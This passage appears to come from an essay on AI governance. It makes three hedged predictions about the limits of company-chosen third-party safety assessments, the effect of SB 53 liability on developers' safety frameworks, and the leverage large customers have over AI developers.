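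If companies keep choosing their assessors and redacting their reports, the assessors will find real faults and get some of them fixed, but they will not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check their main conclusions about the most severe risks. METR's work at OpenAI supports the prediction about faults, and its redacted report on Anthropic supports the prediction about evidence. Confidence is about 70%, because both programs are only weeks old and the companies may loosen their terms. A single report that let outside experts check such a conclusion without access to confidential material would refute the prediction about evidence.

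Where the law punishes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, they will publish them on time but avoid measurable promises. SB 53 encourages this because a vague promise is hard to break. Confidence in this prediction is about 65%, since the EU could require more detail. The median framework scored 18% on SaferAI's criteria in 2025, and a median above 35% on the same criteria would refute the prediction.

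Finally, if a large customer, such as a government, made its contracts depend on fixing specific faults that outsiders had found, developers would fix most of them within a year. Similar threats worked on Gap's suppliers and on factories in Bangladesh. But few customers matter as much to an AI developer as Gap does to a factory, and a government that depends on a model may be unwilling to give it up. Confidence in this prediction is about 60%, and lower for faults that would delay development by months to fix. The prediction is wrong if a developer loses such a contract, or clearly stands to lose it, and has not fixed most of the faults a year later.
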